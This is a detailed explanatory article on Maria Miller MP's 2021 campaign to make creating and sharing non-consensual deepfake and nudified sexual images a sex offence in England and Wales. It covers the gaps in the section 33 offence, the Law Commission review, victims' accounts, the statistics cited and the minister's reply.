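# Maria Miller's 2021 call to criminalise non-consensual deepfake pornography

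## The law on intimate images before Miller's call

In 2021 Maria Miller, then the Conservative MP for Basingstoke, called for a new sex offence in England and Wales of making or sharing a sexually explicit deepfake or "nudified" image of someone without that person's consent. A deepfake is an image or video that software has altered or generated so that a real person appears in it, though in the debate over Miller's proposal the word meant a sexually explicit one made without consent. Nudification software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic image of that person naked. Miller put the case to the BBC in August and to the House of Commons on 2 December. The proposal mattered because the main offence against sharing intimate pictures, which Miller had helped to bring about six years earlier, covered neither kind of fake. Someone who made a pornographic deepfake of a colleague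 and sent it round the office could be prosecuted only if the facts fitted an older law, such as those on harassment or offensive messages.

Miller was culture secretary and minister for women and equalities from 2012 to 2014. She began campaigning on intimate images soon after leaving the cabinet, and chaired the Commons Women and Equalities Committee from 2015 to 2020. She had already made most of her 2021 demands in one of those years.

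### Deepfakes and nudification

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who, in late 2017, began posting pornographic videos with film actresses' faces laid over the performers'. The usual method at the time was to train a neural network (a program that learns from examples) on many pictures of two people. One part of the network learned to reduce any face to a compact record of its expression, angle and lighting. Two other parts each learned to rebuild one person's face from that record. The user then fed in the performer's face, frame by frame, and the program rebuilt it as the victim's. The body and the movement therefore came from a real sexual recording of somebody else. For this reason, Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, counts two victims: the woman whose face the maker uses and the adult actress whose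 face it replaces.

DeepNude, a desktop program that appeared in June 2019, could make a fake nude image of a woman from a single photograph. Its developer had trained it on pictures of naked women, and it replaced the clothed parts of the photograph with a body generated to fit. It worked only on women. The developer withdrew it within days, after press coverage, but copies continued to circulate. In a nudified image, the face and setting come from a genuine photograph of the victim and the program generates the naked body, so no recording of a second person is used.

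The two techniques start from different materials, and the law of the time excluded each of them by a separate rule.

### The 2014 campaign

A constituent brought the problem of "revenge pornography" to Miller early in 2014, according to the Basingstoke Conservatives, her local party. On 19 June she raised it in an adjournment debate, a short debate without a vote at the end of a Commons sitting. She said that between 20 and 30 websites open to British viewers carried sexual pictures of women posted without their consent, and that one site charged victims $400 to remove a picture. The justice minister Shailesh Vara listed laws that might already apply, from the Obscene Publications Act 1959 to the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. Miller asked how many convictions those laws had produced, but Vara had no figure for such cases, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *48 Maria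 Miller debates involving the Ministry of Justice*.

The Herald reported that the prime minister, David Cameron, backed her within weeks. That October, Miller (2014) wrote in *We need a new law on revenge pornography* that 149 victims had gone to eight police forces for help, but only six cautions or charges had followed. She defined the wrong as posting sexual images online without the consent of the person depicted, and wanted the new offence placed alongside voyeurism in the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

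The House of Lords agreed to a new offence on 20 October 2014 without a vote, according to PinkNews' *House of Lords agrees to make revenge porn a criminal offence* (2014). Hansard's *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill Debate* (2014) records that the Commons accepted it on 1 December, in a debate where Miller was already pressing the internet industry for a code of practice on taking images down. In *Government announces new "revenge porn" legislation*, Bedat (2014) presents the change as following Miller's call. Liberal Democrat peers had also contributed by tabling an earlier version, and one of them, Lord Marks, singled out the Cambridge MP Julian Huppert for raising the matter in the Commons.

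Parliament created the offence Miller wanted, but in a different form from the one she had sought. It placed the offence outside the Sexual Offences Act, so victims had no automatic right to anonymity, and it required more than a lack of consent for a conviction.

### The section 33 offence

Section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* came into force on 13 April 2015, a date that the law firm Foot Anstey's *"Revenge Porn" and Section 33* gives. To convict, a court had to be sure of five things:

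1. The accused disclosed an image, which means giving it, showing it or making it available to another person by any means. Sending it only to the person depicted did not count.
2. The image was a photograph or film: it looked photographic, and at least part of it had come from a camera.
3. It was private, meaning that it showed something not ordinarily seen in public, and it was sexual, meaning that it showed exposed genitals or the pubic area, or that a reasonable person would consider it sexual.
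4. The person depicted had not consented to the disclosure.
5. The accused intended to cause that person distress.

The maximum sentence was two years in prison. The Act gave defences for preventing or investigating crime and for journalism that the accused reasonably believed to be in the public interest. A third defence applied if the accused reasonably believed that the material had already been published for payment, and had no reason to think that the person shown had objected.

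The first gap lay in the third element. Under section 35, an altered or combined picture did not count as private and sexual if only the alteration made it so, which excluded nudified photographs. It also did not count if only the alteration put the victim into the sexual scene, which excluded deepfakes. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give almost exactly this second case, an ordinary photograph of a person merged with a sexual photograph in which that person had not appeared. An entirely computer-generated picture failed at the second element, because no part of it came from a camera. Retouching a genuine nude did not take it outside the offence, because the original was already private and sexual.

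So the drafters had considered faked pictures and decided not to cover them. The Ministry of Justice, in the UK Government's *Factsheet* of October 2014, set out the exclusion and described the focus of the offence as "on photographic material", but argued for neither. The likeliest explanation is that everyone had a different kind of case in mind. In the Lords debate of 20 October, reported in Hansard's *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill Debate* (2014), Lord Marks described pictures taken with consent in the privacy of a relationship and then displayed to the world by a former lover. Miller's speech in June had described the same thing. A faked picture involves no such breach of trust, and making a convincing one took some skill with editing software in 2014, though much less three years later. McGlynn and Rackley (2021), two law professors who had argued since 2017 that the criminal law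 should cover "sexualised photoshopping", point in their briefing *Intimate Image Abuse* to Scotland and Australia as places that already included altered images.

The second gap was the fifth element, the motive requirement. Parliament had other models. Miller's definition needed only the absence of consent, while the Liberal Democrat amendment needed absence of consent and actual distress, whatever the sharer had intended. Baroness Kennedy, a Labour peer and barrister, told the Lords that the issue was consent and that the law should not speculate about motives (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Baroness Kennedy of Shaws and Baroness Morris of Bolton*). The government chose to require intended distress, then tightened the requirement with section 33(8), under which a court could not find the intention merely because distress was the "natural and probable consequence" of the disclosure.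 A man who sold pictures, or passed them round a group of friends for a laugh, could say truthfully that he had never meant the woman to find out. For deepfakes, this gap was arguably as serious as the first. People who trade fakes of celebrities or acquaintances among strangers often have no wish to reach the victim, so a law that included altered images but kept the motive requirement would still not have covered many of them.

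It is hard to say how many prosecutions the intent requirement prevented. Hansard's *Policing and Crime Bill Debate* (2016) records the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Grender comparing 206 prosecutions in the offence's first year with 2,130 cases that police forces had told a television survey they had dealt with. But cases fail for many reasons, and Grender herself stressed that victims, who had no right to anonymity, feared publicity. She was speaking for amendments that would, among other things, have extended the offence to threats. Lord Faulks, who had taken section 33 through the Lords as a minister, replied that the law had not had enough time to become established. Parliament added threats in 2021, a few weeks before Miller spoke to the BBC, but the amended *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* still required an intention to cause distress.

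### Consent or motive: the argument in 2018

Miller returned to the question when the government introduced a bill against upskirting, taking photographs up a person's clothing without consent. The bill made it a crime only if the photographer acted for sexual gratification or to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim. On 5 September 2018 Miller moved to remove that requirement. She told the Commons that the issue should be "the lack of consent, not the motivation of the perpetrator".

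Her argument was mainly practical. Police would struggle to prove why someone had taken a picture, particularly if the photographer and victim were strangers. Scotland had worked with the same two purposes for eight years and had seen about three cases a year. The head of the Crown Prosecution Service thought that the listed purposes covered the overwhelming majority of cases, but conceded that a suspect might plead "high jinks". Miller also distrusted the official forecast of 29 prosecutions a year. She recalled that prosecutors had once told her to expect fewer than ten revenge pornography cases a year, and convictions were now running at more than 500. Those convictions also weaken her argument, because they show that prosecutors could win many cases with a motive requirement in place.

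The argument against her, which MPs had raised in committee, was that a test of consent alone would criminalise teenagers who had acted thoughtlessly. Miller agreed that the law should not criminalise young people by accident, but asked what message it would send to the girls in the pictures if it excused boys who took the pictures for a laugh. Her second amendment would have outlawed distributing upskirting images. She described it as a stopgap, because she wanted a broader review of the law on sharing images and expected the Law Commission's work to take years. Hansard's *Voyeurism (Offences) (No. 2) Bill Debate* (2018) has the whole exchange. The 2019 Act kept the two purposes.

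Seven weeks after that speech, on 23 October, the cross-party committee of 11 MPs that Miller chaired extended the same principle well beyond upskirting in a report, the Women and Equalities Committee's *Sexual harassment of women and girls in public places* (2018). The House of Commons' *7 ways the Government must tackle sexual harassment of women and girls* (2018) gives its recommendation as a new law against "all non-consensual creation and distribution of intimate sexual images", based on the victim's lack of consent and not on motive. Because it covered creation, such a law could reach someone who produced an image and never showed it to anybody. McGlynn and Rackley list the report among those that had recommended bringing deepfakes within the law.

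By early 2021, Maria Miller had called in a statement on her website for a law against taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate sexual images without consent. The law would cover deepfakes and give victims anonymity. She wanted it to accompany the government's planned legislation on internet platforms, the future Online Safety Bill.

### The Law Commission's review

Meanwhile, in 2019, the Ministry of Justice had asked the Law Commission, the independent statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, to review the law on intimate images. The Commission had already identified the need for a review in its November 2018 report on abusive communications online. According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the terms of reference covered technology that can create realistic sexual images or combine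 existing ones, and how the criminal law dealt with both creating and disseminating them. They also required any proposal to respect freedom of expression. The review dealt with the conduct of individual offenders and excluded indecent images of children and the liability of platforms, on which the government was doing its own work.

On 26 February 2021, the Law Commission published provisional proposals on what it termed intimate image abuse, and the public had until 27 May to respond. It proposed a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive. It also proposed two more serious offences, one for acting with the intention of humiliating, alarming or distressing the victim and one for acting for the purpose of sexual gratification. A fourth offence would cover threats to share. The Commission reported in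 *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims* (2021) that many victims had said there was no prosecution because a specific motive had to be proved.

The Commission had therefore come most of the way to Miller's position on motive. McGlynn and Rackley thought it should have gone further. They wanted a single offence without tiers of seriousness, because the higher tiers again required proof of motive. The tiers also affected who would face notification requirements, the duties to report to the police known as the sex offenders' register. These would apply automatically only to sufficiently serious cases of the sexual gratification offence.

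The Law Commission's four proposed offences covered sharing deepfakes and threatening to share them, but not making them. Its *Intimate image abuse consultation* (2021), a set of slides presented to defence lawyers in March, counts altered images as intimate images "for sharing and threat offences" only. The taking offences applied to real images. Under these proposals, a man who nudified a photograph of his neighbour would commit a crime if he sent the result to a friend or threatened to, but not if he kept it on his own computer. Making a fake was left out even though the review had "making" in its title and the Women and Equalities Committee had asked for a law on creation more than two years before. The Commission told the lawyers that it expected to deliver its final recommendations by the end of 2021, but they appeared in July 2022.

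## What Miller asked for in 2021, and the case for it

### The demand, from August to December

DeepSukebe, a nudification website that opened in 2020, produced realistic results within seconds. Nobody knew who ran it. In August 2021, as the site spread quickly on social media, Miller told the BBC that it was time to consider banning such tools. She wanted Parliament to debate whether to outlaw sexual images "generated digitally without consent", and thought a debate would lead to a change in the law. According to the BBC's *MP Maria Miller wants AI 'nudifying' tool banned*, she also wanted to make distributing sexual images online without consent a sexual offence, and to require software companies, which she called "complicit in a very serious crime", to design their products so that people could not use them in this way.

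The offence Miller described in August covered sharing the images. She said that making them fell "mostly outside of the law", but did not yet explicitly ask for a crime of making an image and keeping it. Outlawing the images themselves would presumably have covered that too.

A ban on the tools would have been hard to enforce. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey for the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, reports that after DeepNude's creators withdrew it, two new services charged as little as $1 a picture for what they said was a better version, and the creators sold the business for $30,000. DeepSukebe's web host cut it off after an enquiry from a journalist, but the site was back with a new host in less than a day, according to HuffPost's *A Powerful New Deepfake Tool Has Digitally Undressed Thousands Of Women*. HuffPost withheld the site's name,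 but the site's slogan and traffic figure match those that Maria Miller MP later gave for DeepSukebe in a consultation response. An offence aimed at users would have been more practical to enforce, because the police can find a user in Britain more easily than an anonymous operator in an unknown country.

On 26 October Miller gave evidence to a sub-committee of the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which was examining the draft Online Safety Bill. She said nudification software was "currently totally legal" and worked only on women. Her main point was that the strength of the bill's duties on internet platforms would depend on the criminal law. If posting a sexual image of someone without consent was lawful, people could defend it as free expression, and the debate would be about what platforms should do with "legal but harmful" material. The bill would also regulate companies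 without giving victims any new means of redress against the person responsible. According to UK Parliament's transcript, she attributed this omission to a fear of creating a "Christmas tree" bill, one to which every MP adds a favourite cause. The bill's dependence on the criminal law was perhaps her best argument for acting quickly, since a regulator cannot easily require platforms to treat something as illegal content before Parliament has made it illegal.

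Making the images became central to Maria Miller MP's call in the press notice for the December debate. She wanted a law "to make it a sex crime to create and distribute deepfake images". She also wanted it to be a sex crime to use nudification software to create nude images, and did not mention distribution. In her speech on 2 December (Hansard, 2021), she asked for new offences of "taking, making and sharing" intimate images without consent, including deepfakes and nudified images. She said these should be sex offences and could go into the Online Safety Bill or another of a "suite of Bills" that Parliament would consider together. She also asked the government to fast-track the Law Commission's proposals, although these did not include a making offence.

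In the speech, Miller did not separately demand the ban on tools or the duty on software companies, though she complained that developers as well as users had been able to act "with impunity". Interviewed the same day for LBC's *Tory MP calls for criminalisation of non-consensual deepfake pornographic images* (2021), she again asked for making, taking and sharing to be crimes. By December, then, her core demand was a group of sex offences based on the absence of consent, which would apply to real, altered and generated images. She did not define an intimate image in the speech, or propose a maximum sentence or any defences.

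Classifying the crime as a sex offence would have had practical effects. For *Shattering Lives and Myths*, a study Miller drew on, McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson interviewed 25 victims of image abuse in the UK in 2018, along with police officers, lawyers and support workers. One woman said she would never go to the police again without the anonymity that victims of sexual offences have. A police officer said he had been unable to get a sexual harm prevention order, which restricts what an offender may do, against a man he considered high risk. Parliament could also attach notification requirements to a sex offence, as it had for the most serious upskirting cases.

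### The argument from consent and harm

Miller based her case on consent. She told the Commons that the decision to create and share a deepfake or nudified image was a "highly sinister, predatory and sexualised act" done without the consent of the person in it. The criminal law recognised sexual acts without consent offline as crimes such as sexual assault and rape, but people could inflict what she called sexual attacks on women and girls online and face no criminal consequences.

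The comparison with assault and rape is open to an obvious objection, because those crimes involve the victim's body, whereas the naked body in a nudified photograph is invented. Voyeurism is a closer equivalent, but even a voyeur sees something real. However, McGlynn and colleagues found that many of their interviewees experienced image abuse as a form of sexual assault, and one called it a digital version of rape, though most were talking about real pictures. The researchers argue that fakes do just as significant harm because an untrained eye can hardly tell them from real images. That is persuasive when other people see the picture, since an employer who believes it is genuine will not treat the victim any better because a program made it. It is less persuasive when only the maker sees the image.

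The harms that Miller listed are also strong evidence for a sharing offence but weaker evidence for a making offence, because nearly all of them begin when the victim finds out about the image or somebody else sees it. She spoke of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, of damage to physical health and relationships, and of reported self-harm and attempted suicide. Some victims lost money because they took time off work or withdrew from the internet, which most jobs now require. The case for a making offence has to rest mainly on consent. A man who makes a nude image of a colleague with an app has used her sexually against her will, whether or not she ever learns of it. A making offence could also be justified as prevention, though Miller did not spell this out. An image on a private computer can reach thousands of people in minutes, and if the offence begins with sharing,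 the police can act only after that has happened. Miller treated making and sharing together in her speech, so she never had to say which of these reasons justified punishing someone who kept an image private. That question was still in dispute years later.

Miller presented the problem as violence against women, and the software was good evidence for that. When HuffPost's reporter gave DeepSukebe a photograph of a man, the site added breasts and a vulva. Ivan Bravo, the developer of another nudification tool, admitted to the BBC that it was sexist for the technology to work only on women, but the solution he preferred was a version for men. Miller also told MPs that academics widely regarded deepfakes as the future of violence against women online. She gave no source, but was probably thinking of Clare McGlynn, who co-wrote *Shattering Lives and Myths* and had worked with her for several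 years. McGlynn (2021) had given a similar warning that May in *Professor Clare McGlynn warns of 'epidemic' of deepfake pornography*.

### Easy tools and an unclear law

The case for urgency was that the technology no longer required any skill. Miller said anyone with a phone could now make an indecent image of somebody in seconds. This was true of nudified photographs, and the change had been quick. One commercial service that Ajder and colleagues examined in 2019 needed 250 photographs of the target and two days to produce a face-swapped video. DeepNude took 30 seconds that summer, but users had to install it and pay $50 to remove a large watermark. DeepSukebe ran in a web browser and was free for one picture every two hours. Users who wanted more could pay in cryptocurrency or earn up to 100 extra pictures by bringing in visitors. A convincing video of a private person probably still took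 more effort than Miller suggested, since few people have hundreds of usable photographs online.

The ease of nudification changed who was at risk. Face-swapped videos had mostly shown celebrities, but Henry Ajder, first author of the Deeptrace survey, told HuffPost that most people using the new tools wanted "to target people they know". DeepSukebe's referral scheme encouraged them to do it publicly. Thousands of people posted their personal links online, sometimes with pictures of the co-workers, classmates or former girlfriends they had chosen to undress. Miller described the scheme to the Commons with disgust and added that it was "not against the law".

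She blamed the two gaps in the section 33 offence, which concerned altered images and motive. She said the police could conclude that there was no intention to cause distress if the sharer had sent the image to thousands of strangers but not to the woman in it. Her statement that deepfakes "are not against the law" went too far, because older offences could apply in some circumstances. She was more accurate on LBC, where she said the law was "not clear" to a victim who asked the police for help.

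### Helen and Alana

Miller used two women's accounts to show what this meant in practice. "Helen" was Helen Mort, a poet from Sheffield, who had already spoken publicly under her own name. Someone had taken ordinary photographs from her social media, including holiday pictures and some from her pregnancy, and uploaded them to a pornographic website, inviting other users to merge her face with violent sexual images. The pictures had been online for years before an acquaintance told her. Miller said Mort found out in 2019, but *Author Helen Mort discusses her experience of deepfake image abuse* (Linnecar, 2026) gives the year as 2021.

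Some of the pictures were obvious fakes and others were "chilling". Mort told the BBC in *'Deepfake porn images still give me nightmares'* that she at first felt ashamed, "as if I'd done something wrong", and then became anxious about leaving the house. The police told her they could do nothing. Aislinn O'Connell, a law lecturer at Royal Holloway, told the BBC that both gaps in section 33 applied to the case, since the original photographs were not sexual and the person responsible had apparently not meant to distress Mort. The case did not count as harassment either, because he had not directed his conduct at her.

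Mort said that the person who posted her photographs had written that they wanted to see her humiliated. If O'Connell's reading is right, even an open wish to humiliate a woman was not enough for section 33 when she was not meant to find out. This makes Mort's case a strong example of Miller's complaint about motive. The case has less to do with nudification apps, since the site's users were editing photographs together and some of the results were crude. That supports defining the offence by the image and the lack of consent, as Miller did, rather than by the software.

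Mort, herself a victim, had started a petition for a law against both creating and distributing such images. More than 3,400 people had signed it when the BBC reported her story. In her speech, Miller took up the call to criminalise creating the images.

Strangers had seen faked intimate images of "Alana" (a pseudonym) across the internet, an experience she called "life-ruining". She felt violated by the perpetrator and then again "because society doesn't recognise your harm". Her words support a reason for legislating other than the hope of more convictions. If part of the harm is that the authorities don't recognise it, a clear offence has some value to victims even when the police never identify a suspect.

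Miller took Alana's account from McGlynn's work and cited *Shattering Lives and Myths*. The study's longest account of a faked-image case is about another woman, "Sarah", and would have supported Miller's case just as well. A man had pasted Sarah's face into hardcore pornography and posted it under her real name, with her Facebook profile picture. No offence clearly covered what he had done, so a police officer rang him, gave him an "informal caution" and threatened to search his computers. Sarah thought the threat was a complete bluff, but it worked, and she never heard from the man again. She later felt angry that he had no criminal record.

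These accounts establish that fakes can do severe and lasting damage. McGlynn and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, universities, social media groups and word of mouth, which is a sensible way to study harm but not to measure how common it is. Miller relied on figures to show the scale of the problem.

### What the figures measured

The best-known figure Miller cited is that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that all of the pornographic ones targeted women. She credited it to Sensity in her speech and to Deeptrace, the company's earlier name, in her press notice. In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 96% of the total. The rest came mainly from YouTube channels that specialised in deepfakes.

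The count covered only public videos that the researchers could find through such sites, channels and searches. It excluded still images, and therefore nudification, as well as anything sent privately. The finding about women came from the five largest of the specialist sites that the researchers analysed. They extracted names from the videos and looked up each person's sex and profession in Wikidata, a public database. Wikidata mostly lists people who are already well known, which must partly explain why 99% of the women identified worked in entertainment. For the same reason, the method would have missed someone like Alana. The figure supports Miller's claim that people used deepfake video overwhelmingly to make pornography of women, but it provides little information about the private individuals at the centre of her speech.

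The press notice repeated Deeptrace's statement that the number of videos had risen by "almost 100%" from 2018 to 2019. The survey's totals, 7,964 in December 2018 and 14,678 seven months later, give a rise of 84%. HuffPost's *MP Demands Deepfake Porn And 'Nudifying' Images Are Made Sex Crimes* printed the 96% figure as 97% before the debate. Miller later gave a Sensity range of 90% to 95% in her consultation response. Queen Mary University of London's *Deepfakes and consent* still uses the original 96%, seven years after the count and long after the tools the survey covered had gone out of date.

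Miller's weakest statistic was the rise of "almost 90% in the past 12 months". She gave it straight after describing deepfakes and "other forms of intimate image abuse", so a listener could easily have taken it as a figure for deepfakes. It comes from the Revenge Porn Helpline, a Home Office-funded service that helps people get images taken down. The helpline's *2020 Hindsight* reports that the service supported 1,681 people in 2019 and 3,146 in 2020, an increase of 87%. The figure was therefore for the calendar year 2020, as the press notice said, and covered every kind of intimate image abuse. Much of the growth came from sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release someone's pictures unless the person pays. Sextortion cases rose by 160%, and three-quarters of the victims were men.

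The Helpline's cases grew by a further 40% in 2021, to 4,406. But it later reported that cases in which someone had actually shared a private sexual image fell by 1%, to just under 1,000. By 2023 the total was nearly 19,000, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Revenge Porn Helpline Reveals 106% Increase in Reports* (2024). Sextortion was the largest category, at 34%. All this is good evidence that more people were seeking help over intimate images and that the rise began with the lockdowns, as Miller said, but it doesn't show how many of the images were fake.

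Miller also told the Commons that one nudifying app had received "a staggering 38 million hits" in the first seven months of 2021. The app was DeepSukebe, and HuffPost had published the same number. The figure covers visits to the website from anywhere in the world, and the United States was the largest source of traffic in the month before HuffPost's article. Many visitors may never have uploaded a picture. The site's referral scheme also inflated the total, because users earned free images when other people clicked on their links, and they started hundreds of Reddit discussions just to click on one another's. The number was still enough to support Miller's point that such services were not hidden in obscure corners of the internet. DeepSukebe received more than five million visits in June 2021, compared with about 545,000 for DeepNude in June 2019, the month DeepNude launched.

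Traffic has since spread across many more sites. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that 31 sites drew a total of almost 21 million visits in May 2025, nearly four million of them to the most popular. Clothoff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits to its main address that October, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). On these numbers, DeepSukebe was busier in 2021 than any site in ISD's survey, though the counting methods may differ.

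## The minister's reply and the argument over waiting for the Law Commission

James Cartlidge, a junior justice minister, replied to Miller on 2 December. He expressed sympathy for victims but did not commit to a new offence. He agreed that the practice was "grotesque", said the government needed to "stamp it out", and hoped she was satisfied that the law could "in most scenarios" deal with it. A few minutes earlier he had been more cautious, telling MPs that someone who shared a deepfake of an adult "may" (he stressed the word) be committing an existing offence in some circumstances. Most of the laws he relied on, which Hansard records, were a poor fit for the cases Miller had described.

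### Images of children

Cartlidge began with fakes of children, although they were not Miller's subject. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, make or share an indecent photograph of a child, or a "pseudo-photograph", an image that looks like a photograph but may be computer-generated. The prosecution must prove that the accused acted deliberately and knew what sort of image it was, but need not prove a motive. The maximum sentence is ten years. Possessing such an image is a separate offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also made it an offence to possess obscene pictures of children that are not photographs, such as cartoons. The maximum sentence for that offence is three years.

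Cartlidge was right that the laws on indecent images of children were strong. They also show that Parliament already knew how to write the kind of offence Miller wanted. A man who nudified a photograph of a 17-year-old girl committed a serious crime as soon as he made an indecent image, but if she was 18, he committed no crime by making it and perhaps none by posting it. Cartlidge justified the strictness by saying that people may make these images from pictures of real abuse, and that viewing them creates a demand that leads to more abuse. That reasoning applies much less to adults, so the comparison does not settle whether making a fake in private should be a crime.

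### A stranger posts a fake as a joke

For adults, Cartlidge named five kinds of offence. Suppose a stranger nudifies a woman's holiday photograph and posts the result on a public website as a joke, without ever sending it to her. The section 33 offence does not apply, because only the alteration made the picture sexual and he did not intend to distress her.

The offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, does not cover strangers. Odysseos (2023), writing for the law firm Olliers, explains that the prosecution must prove that the accused and the victim were "personally connected", that he behaved in this way repeatedly or continuously, that the behaviour had a serious effect on her, and that he knew or ought to have known it would. Cartlidge told MPs that the offence covered ex-partners, but in December 2021 it did so only if the two still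 lived together, according to the government's factsheet *Amendment to the controlling or coercive behaviour offence*. Parliament had voted earlier that year to remove this condition, but the change did not take effect until 5 April 2023, under *The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2023*.

Under section 1 of the *Malicious Communications Act 1988*, the prosecution must prove that the accused sent another person something indecent or grossly offensive, a threat, or information he knew or believed to be false. One of his purposes must have been to cause distress or anxiety to the recipient, or to someone else he meant the contents to reach. The maximum sentence is two years. The stranger could credibly deny having that purpose, since he did not mean the woman to see the picture. In 2021 he might also have argued that he had not sent it to anyone. The Crown Prosecution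 Service's guidelines of August 2018, reprinted in Richardson's *New Social Media Guidelines CPS*, warned that a post on a website "may not suffice as sending to another". The Court of Appeal largely removed the difficulty over sending in *R v BLC* (2024), a case about abusive posts on a judge and two advocates. It held that a website post could be an offence if the person posting it intended the contents to reach their subject and cause distress, so the joker would still escape conviction.

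Section 127 of the *Communications Act 2003* is more promising. It makes it an offence to send over a public network anything "grossly offensive or of an indecent, obscene or menacing character", and posting counts as sending. The prosecution does not have to prove that the sender's purpose was to cause distress. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), a House of Lords case about racist telephone messages to an MP's offices, Lord Bingham held that the offence is complete when the message is sent, even if nobody hears it. He asked whether the message was liable to cause gross offence "to those to whom it relates". The sender must have intended this or known that people might take the message that way.

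The woman in the picture is clearly someone to whom it relates, and a man who digitally undresses a stranger as a joke would struggle to deny that he saw the risk. Joking is not an automatic defence. *Cobban and Borders v DPP* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2024) records that in September 2022 a trial judge convicted two men under section 127 for messages to a group, although she found that they had meant them as jokes. The prosecution could instead argue that the picture is indecent, but that would not capture what was wrong with it, because a nude photograph that the woman had posted herself might be just as indecent.

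Cartlidge had one offence that could cover the example. The prosecutors' guidelines mentioned merging a person's face with someone else's nude body as a possible crime. But police and prosecutors had reasons to hesitate. The Crown Prosecution Service told Parliament that the threshold for these offences was high in order to protect freedom of expression. Bevan Brittan's *Policing social media* reports that its 2016 guidelines required more than "banter or humour, even if distasteful to some". By 2018 a specialist division had to approve any charge based on gross offence, indecency or obscenity. The maximum sentence was six months. Prosecutors also had to bring the case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. By the time Helen Mort learned of her pictures, some and possibly all of the three years had passed.

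Section 127 also covers messages that the sender knows to be false, but only if he sends them to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety to another person. Someone who shared a deepfake as a joke can again answer that he was only joking, and his answer is stronger if he labelled the picture as a fake.

Harassment requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two incidents, and the accused must have known, or ought to have known, that it amounted to harassment. Cartlidge cited the conviction of someone who had uploaded pictures of a fully clothed colleague beside pornographic pictures of women of similar build. The case showed that a court could punish the sexual misuse of an innocent, unaltered photograph. But one post by a stranger is not a course of conduct, and even several posts might not count as harassment if he had not directed them at the woman.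 O'Connell had seen this difficulty in Mort's case.

The last offence, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, was encouraging someone else to commit a communications offence. The accused must do something capable of encouraging a crime, and must intend to encourage it or believe that it will happen. The prosecutors' guidelines gave the example of a coordinated attack on one person. Urging other users to repost the picture might make the stranger guilty, but only if reposting it would be a crime. Inviting them to make more fakes would not be enough, because making fakes was legal.

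That leaves section 127(1), a minor offence, as the only realistic charge. If the stranger had sent the picture to the woman to humiliate her, the 1988 Act would have applied easily, and so would harassment law if he kept doing it. The existing law worked best against a man who wanted his victim to know. Miller was mainly concerned with men who didn't care whether the victim knew or preferred that she didn't, and "in most scenarios" overstated how well the law covered them. None of the communications offences on the list covered making an image, since they all required sending something. Some campaigners overstated the gap in the law. McGlynn and Rackley (2021), in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse*, wrote that no law covered altered images or deepfake pornography. They were right that there was no dedicated offence, but they overlooked section 127.

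Cartlidge acknowledged concerns about the communications offences. When consulting on them in a separate project, the Law Commission had said that they "suffer from a range of problems" (PoliticsHome, *Greater protections for victims of online abuse proposed by Law Commission*). Its final report came out in July 2021. Cartlidge said the culture secretary was inclined to adopt three of the recommended offences, covering harmful, false and threatening communications. This would not have helped much with the example, because the harm-based offence required an intention to cause harm. The Commission also intended that offence to replace section 127(1), so unless Parliament also passed a new law on intimate images, the reform could have removed the best charge available against the joker in the example.

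### What platforms could do

Cartlidge also saw "a major role" for the websites that host the images. Pornhub, Twitter and Reddit had announced bans on deepfakes, and Facebook was using machine learning to find near-nude pictures shared without permission. He added that the dating app Bumble automatically blurred nude images in chats. Blurring protects the recipient of an unwanted picture but doesn't help the woman in it. The bans were more relevant, but they did not apply to the specialist sites where Deeptrace had found most of the videos.

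The draft Online Safety Bill would apply more widely. Every company it covered would have to act against illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could fine those that did not comply up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying annual turnover. The largest platforms would also have to address material that was legal but harmful to adults. Cartlidge said the bill would tackle "criminal deepfake pornography". As Miller had warned in October, doing so depended on the criminal law, and no offence dealt specifically with deepfakes of adults.

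The dependence was practical as well as legal. A moderator who receives a complaint about the stranger's picture must decide whether it is illegal. If the offence depends on motive, the moderator has to guess why an anonymous user posted the picture, whereas if it depends on consent, the woman can say that she did not agree. She could still be mistaken or lying, but she has direct knowledge of whether she agreed. McGlynn (2022), in *Online Safety Bill*, pointed out that the version then before Parliament obliged companies to act only where content "amounts to" an offence, while an earlier draft had required only reasonable grounds to believe that it did. McGlynn and Woods warned the same committee of MPs that intimate images outside the criminal offences would count only as harmful content. A small deepfake site could then have left the stranger's picture up without breaching any duty to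 adults, unless it accepted that section 127 applied.

### "Whack-a-mole"

Miller interrupted to say that Cartlidge had gone through a "shopping list" of laws, and that a list creates gaps. Upskirting was a crime, for example, but "down-blousing", photographing down a woman's top, was not. She asked whether he saw the need for a law broad enough to cover all intimate image abuse, so that Parliament did not have to "play whack-a-mole" by banning each new method after people had started using it.

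The minister called this an excellent point and largely conceded it. He said that individual campaigns generate momentum and become specific offences, which was "the reality of how this place makes law at times". He didn't want to call the process ad hoc, because that would demean the campaigns. But he had just cited two laws made this way as proof of the government's record: the section 33 offence, for which he credited Miller, and the upskirting law that Gina Martin, herself a victim, had campaigned for. Miller was criticising a method that had worked for her in 2015, with good reason, because the offence it produced was out of date by the time deepfakes appeared two years later.

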